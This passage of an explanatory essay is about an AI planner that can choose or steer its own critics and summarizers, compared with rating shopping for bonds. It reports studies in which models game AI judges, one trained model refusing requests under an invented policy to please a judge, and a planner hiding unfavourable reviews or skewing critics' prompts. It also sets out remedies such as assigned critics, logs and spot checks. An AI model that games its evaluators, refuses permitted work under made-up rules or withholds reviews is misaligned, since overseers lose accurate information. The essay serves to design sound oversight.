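The same calculation applies to summaries. If each of five summarizers writes accurately but leaves out the worst risk 20 percent of the time, at least one of the five summaries will omit it 67 percent of the time, and the planner can choose that one. Such a summary is hard to fault. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no passage to inspect, so a summary can be fully supported by its source and still lack a decisive condition. *When Summaries Distort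 Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that fluent AI summaries can change what readers decide.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions have become the most common failure in AI-written summaries of patient records. The paper's detector learned which facts belong in a summary from older ones written by clinicians, then checked new summaries for a few cents each. A utility replacing its pump controls for the first time would have no such collection of good summaries to train a detector on.

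The manager needs only the summary or the criticism to mention the flood risk. Both omit it 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if the summarizer and critic are assigned, but 45 percent of the time if the planner picks each from five candidates.

### When critics make the same mistakes

Real critics are unlikely to be independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

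In a simple model of correlation in the example, all five critics give the same result with probability c and are otherwise independent. The correlation between any two critics' misses is then c, and the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 0.2c + 0.67(1 − c).

| Correlation between misses | An assigned critic misses the flaw | The planner can find a critic that missed it | All five miss it |
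|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 58% | 4% |
| 0.77 | 20% | 31% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At 0.77, the planner gains much less from choosing among reviews, but the manager also gains much less from reading them all. The figure is only an illustration, because forecasting errors may be more or less alike than errors in criticizing plans.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. As critics improve, each one should miss fewer flaws, but a second critic may add less.

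Taking a vote among critics would waste some of the information that remains. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. For the pump plan, this is a reason to show the manager a lone critic's objection about flood risk even if four others found nothing.

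### What experiments on AI judges have found

No published experiment seems to have let an AI planner choose its own critics and then measured which flaws reached the person deciding. The nearest work covers parts of the problem. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), for example, one process revises both an AI worker and the evaluator that inspects its output. But the rules for accepting a new evaluator stay fixed, so the process can't simply install a lenient one.

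A planner might call a copy of itself, and several studies have tested whether models favor their own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that all of them did, and that some also favored other models from the same family. The size of the bias is disputed. *UDA* (2025) reports figures from −38 to +90 percent on one benchmark, so some models underrated themselves. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early studies confused bias with quality, because a model that writes better answers than its rival is right to prefer them. The stronger reason not to use a copy as a critic is that it probably shares the planner's blind spots.

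There is better evidence that AI systems learn to satisfy a particular judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics, rewarding answers that a fixed AI judge accepted. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 percent and accuracy stayed at 33 percent.

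A second judge may not catch what fooled the first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a model trained to score well with one judge learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and declare its refusal appropriate. These responses also scored highly with two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and the model whose preferences the first judge had learned to imitate.

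A model's answers can become tailored to what a judge rewards without further training of the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that improved another model's instructions by trial and error. The program found that the judge gave weight to certain keywords, so it wrapped every explanation in boilerplate that contained them. A planner that can revise its plan until a critic approves may therefore not need to choose the critic. Arrangers could similarly adjust a mortgage pool until it just qualified for AAA.

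### Taking powers away from the planner

The most direct remedy is for the human side to assign the critic. In the example with independent critics, this cuts the chance of a missed flaw from 67 to 20 percent. The manager still needs to know which critics are good, and general test scores are a poor guide. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly. Each model then reviewed another system's draft answers, 786 of which were correct. One reviewer raised the total to 813, while the other lowered it to 762 because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

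Assignment also works only if nobody can steer it. In simulations of academic peer review in *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), random assignment protected better against collusion as the number of participants grew, but letting reviewers bid for papers defeated that protection. Perhaps a planner should be able to object that a critic lacks a necessary skill. But if it can reject critics without giving a reason, it can keep doing so until it gets a lenient one.

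A full log of the reviews a planner requests is useful even if the planner still chooses its reviewers. A manager who can see that the planner requested five reviews and showed one will ask for the other four, much like the suspicious bond buyers in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model.

The operator's software should keep the log, since a planner that kept it could leave things out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that records of software checks identify the version of the work, the version of the checker, the settings and the raw result. It warns that a system that retries a check until it passes, without recording the attempts, is selecting the best of several results. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) asks researchers to report which AI judges they considered as well as which they used. Recording versions of the plan matters because a planner could change one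 sentence and call the result a new plan. A log would still not show whether the planner had tested its plan on a private copy of the critic or predicted what the critic would write.

The log should also contain the conversation that led to each review. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, asked AI models acting as auditors to estimate a company's reserves, then challenged their estimates without offering new evidence. In nine of twelve model settings, an objection from the audit partner shifted the average estimate significantly. An objection from a colleague or an outside reviewer did so in seven. The models' revised explanations usually reworked the case materials and seldom mentioned the challenge. If a planner disputes a critic's objection and the critic withdraws it, the final review might show no sign of the exchange.

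Equal access to the plan also lets the critic object to flaws that a summary would omit. When an assigned critic reads only a summary that the planner picked from five, the plan's flaw goes unmentioned 74 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when the critic reads the whole plan. In CoWriter, the reviewer reads the current document and the writing goal but not the conversation between the lead agent and the user. This is sensible because the critic needs the planner's evidence but not the planner's opinion of it. *Transect* (2026), a system for examining the records of AI agents, notes that a checker that has seen the original answer is not making a blind, independent assessment, even if it is a different model.

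Someone other than the planner should also write the request to the summarizer or critic. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave AI judges the same answers with and without a sentence about the consequences of the verdict. One judge flagged 33.1 percent of a set of subtly harmful answers as unsafe without the sentence, but only 23.3 percent when told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. The judge's written reasoning never mentioned that sentence. Gupta and colleagues tested only three judges, and the effect was often much smaller. Still, a planner that wrote its own requests could include a sentence like this without anyone noticing its influence.

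Making rewards independent of the verdict is harder to get right. Wang's audit experiment included something like a bribe, in which the client's finance chief mentioned that the company would soon be hiring and had been impressed by the auditor's work, or the partner hinted at a promotion. The hints did not make the models give way more in any setting. The models gave way less, and often named the job hint as a threat to independence. Both hints also contained praise, which may explain part of the effect, and neither was an explicit offer. Still, the experiment suggests that a promise of future work, written into a request, would not sway these models as a fee may sway a rating agency.

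A reward during training is much more powerful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions for a weaker AI judge. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length.

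Rewarding objections still did more good than harm. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, and the critic also prevented the later drop in accuracy that occurred when the solver had only the judge to convince. A manager would find a critic like this useful but tiring, because an objection alone would be weak evidence that the plan was bad.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so well, while one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. Rewarding accuracy therefore looks promising where someone knows the right answer, but nobody knows it for a new pump system. Giving the same reward for either verdict would avoid both biases, but it would not reward effort.

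Spot checks can supply some of the missing answers. Suppose a planner submits 500 routine plans a year, and selective review hides a serious flaw in 20 of them. If the company orders a thorough second review of a random 5 percent of plans, and these reviews catch 80 percent of flaws, it has a 56 percent chance of exposing at least one hidden flaw. The chance of exposing a hidden flaw in a single large project like the pump replacement is only 4 percent, so the company should order a second review of every such project.

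Random checks need to include plans on which the critics agreed. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing the final answers for 48 reports on electricity forecasts, and the two methods disagreed on only five reports. Checking those five proved that the methods were equally accurate, but checking all 48 showed that each had been right only eight times.

### Where the comparison with bonds breaks down

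An arranger could approach only a few recognized agencies, and each was a separate company with its own staff. An AI planner can call the same critic a hundred times at little cost. If the critic misses a flaw 5 percent of the time and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred reviews misses the flaw is about 99 percent.

But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that repeated checks of the same work are not independent. A critic with a 20 percent miss rate might have a one-in-five chance of missing any given flaw on each call, or it might always miss one kind of flaw and always catch the rest. If a plan has one flaw, five calls would give the planner a 67 percent chance of at least one clean review in the first case and a 20 percent chance in the second. Inexpensive copies of the critic also help the manager, who can order many reviews and have software collect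 the objections.

An AI critic can also start each review afresh. Rating agencies seem to have become more generous to companies they had rated for years, and a critic that keeps no memory can't become more lenient in that way. Removing past cases from its instructions may help too. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an AI judge whose instructions contained mostly examples of accepted answers had an acceptance rate 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. Examples skewed equally toward rejection had no comparable effect in the other direction. The tests used short answers to questions about videos, but a critic that accumulates approved plans could also become more lenient.

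Resetting the critic has a drawback, because a critic with no past or future has no reputation to protect. It may also have no fee to gain or future profit to lose. The developer that trains the critic and the company that decides whether to keep using it are affected by those incentives, so pressure on the critic to be accurate has to come through them.

Failures of an AI's plan may be rarer than bond defaults and come later. Agencies rated thousands of bonds, so investors could eventually count how many defaulted in each grade. The utility replaces its pump controls once, and the flood that exposes the flaw might come ten years later, when nobody uses the planner or its critics any more.

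Because AI critics are inexpensive to run and easy to reset, the manager can make up for some of this before approving anything by planting known flaws in copies of old plans, having each critic review them, and counting the misses. Nobody could have tested Moody's this way without its analysts eventually noticing. But somebody has already thought of the planted flaws, so the critics may find them more easily than the flaws in a new plan.
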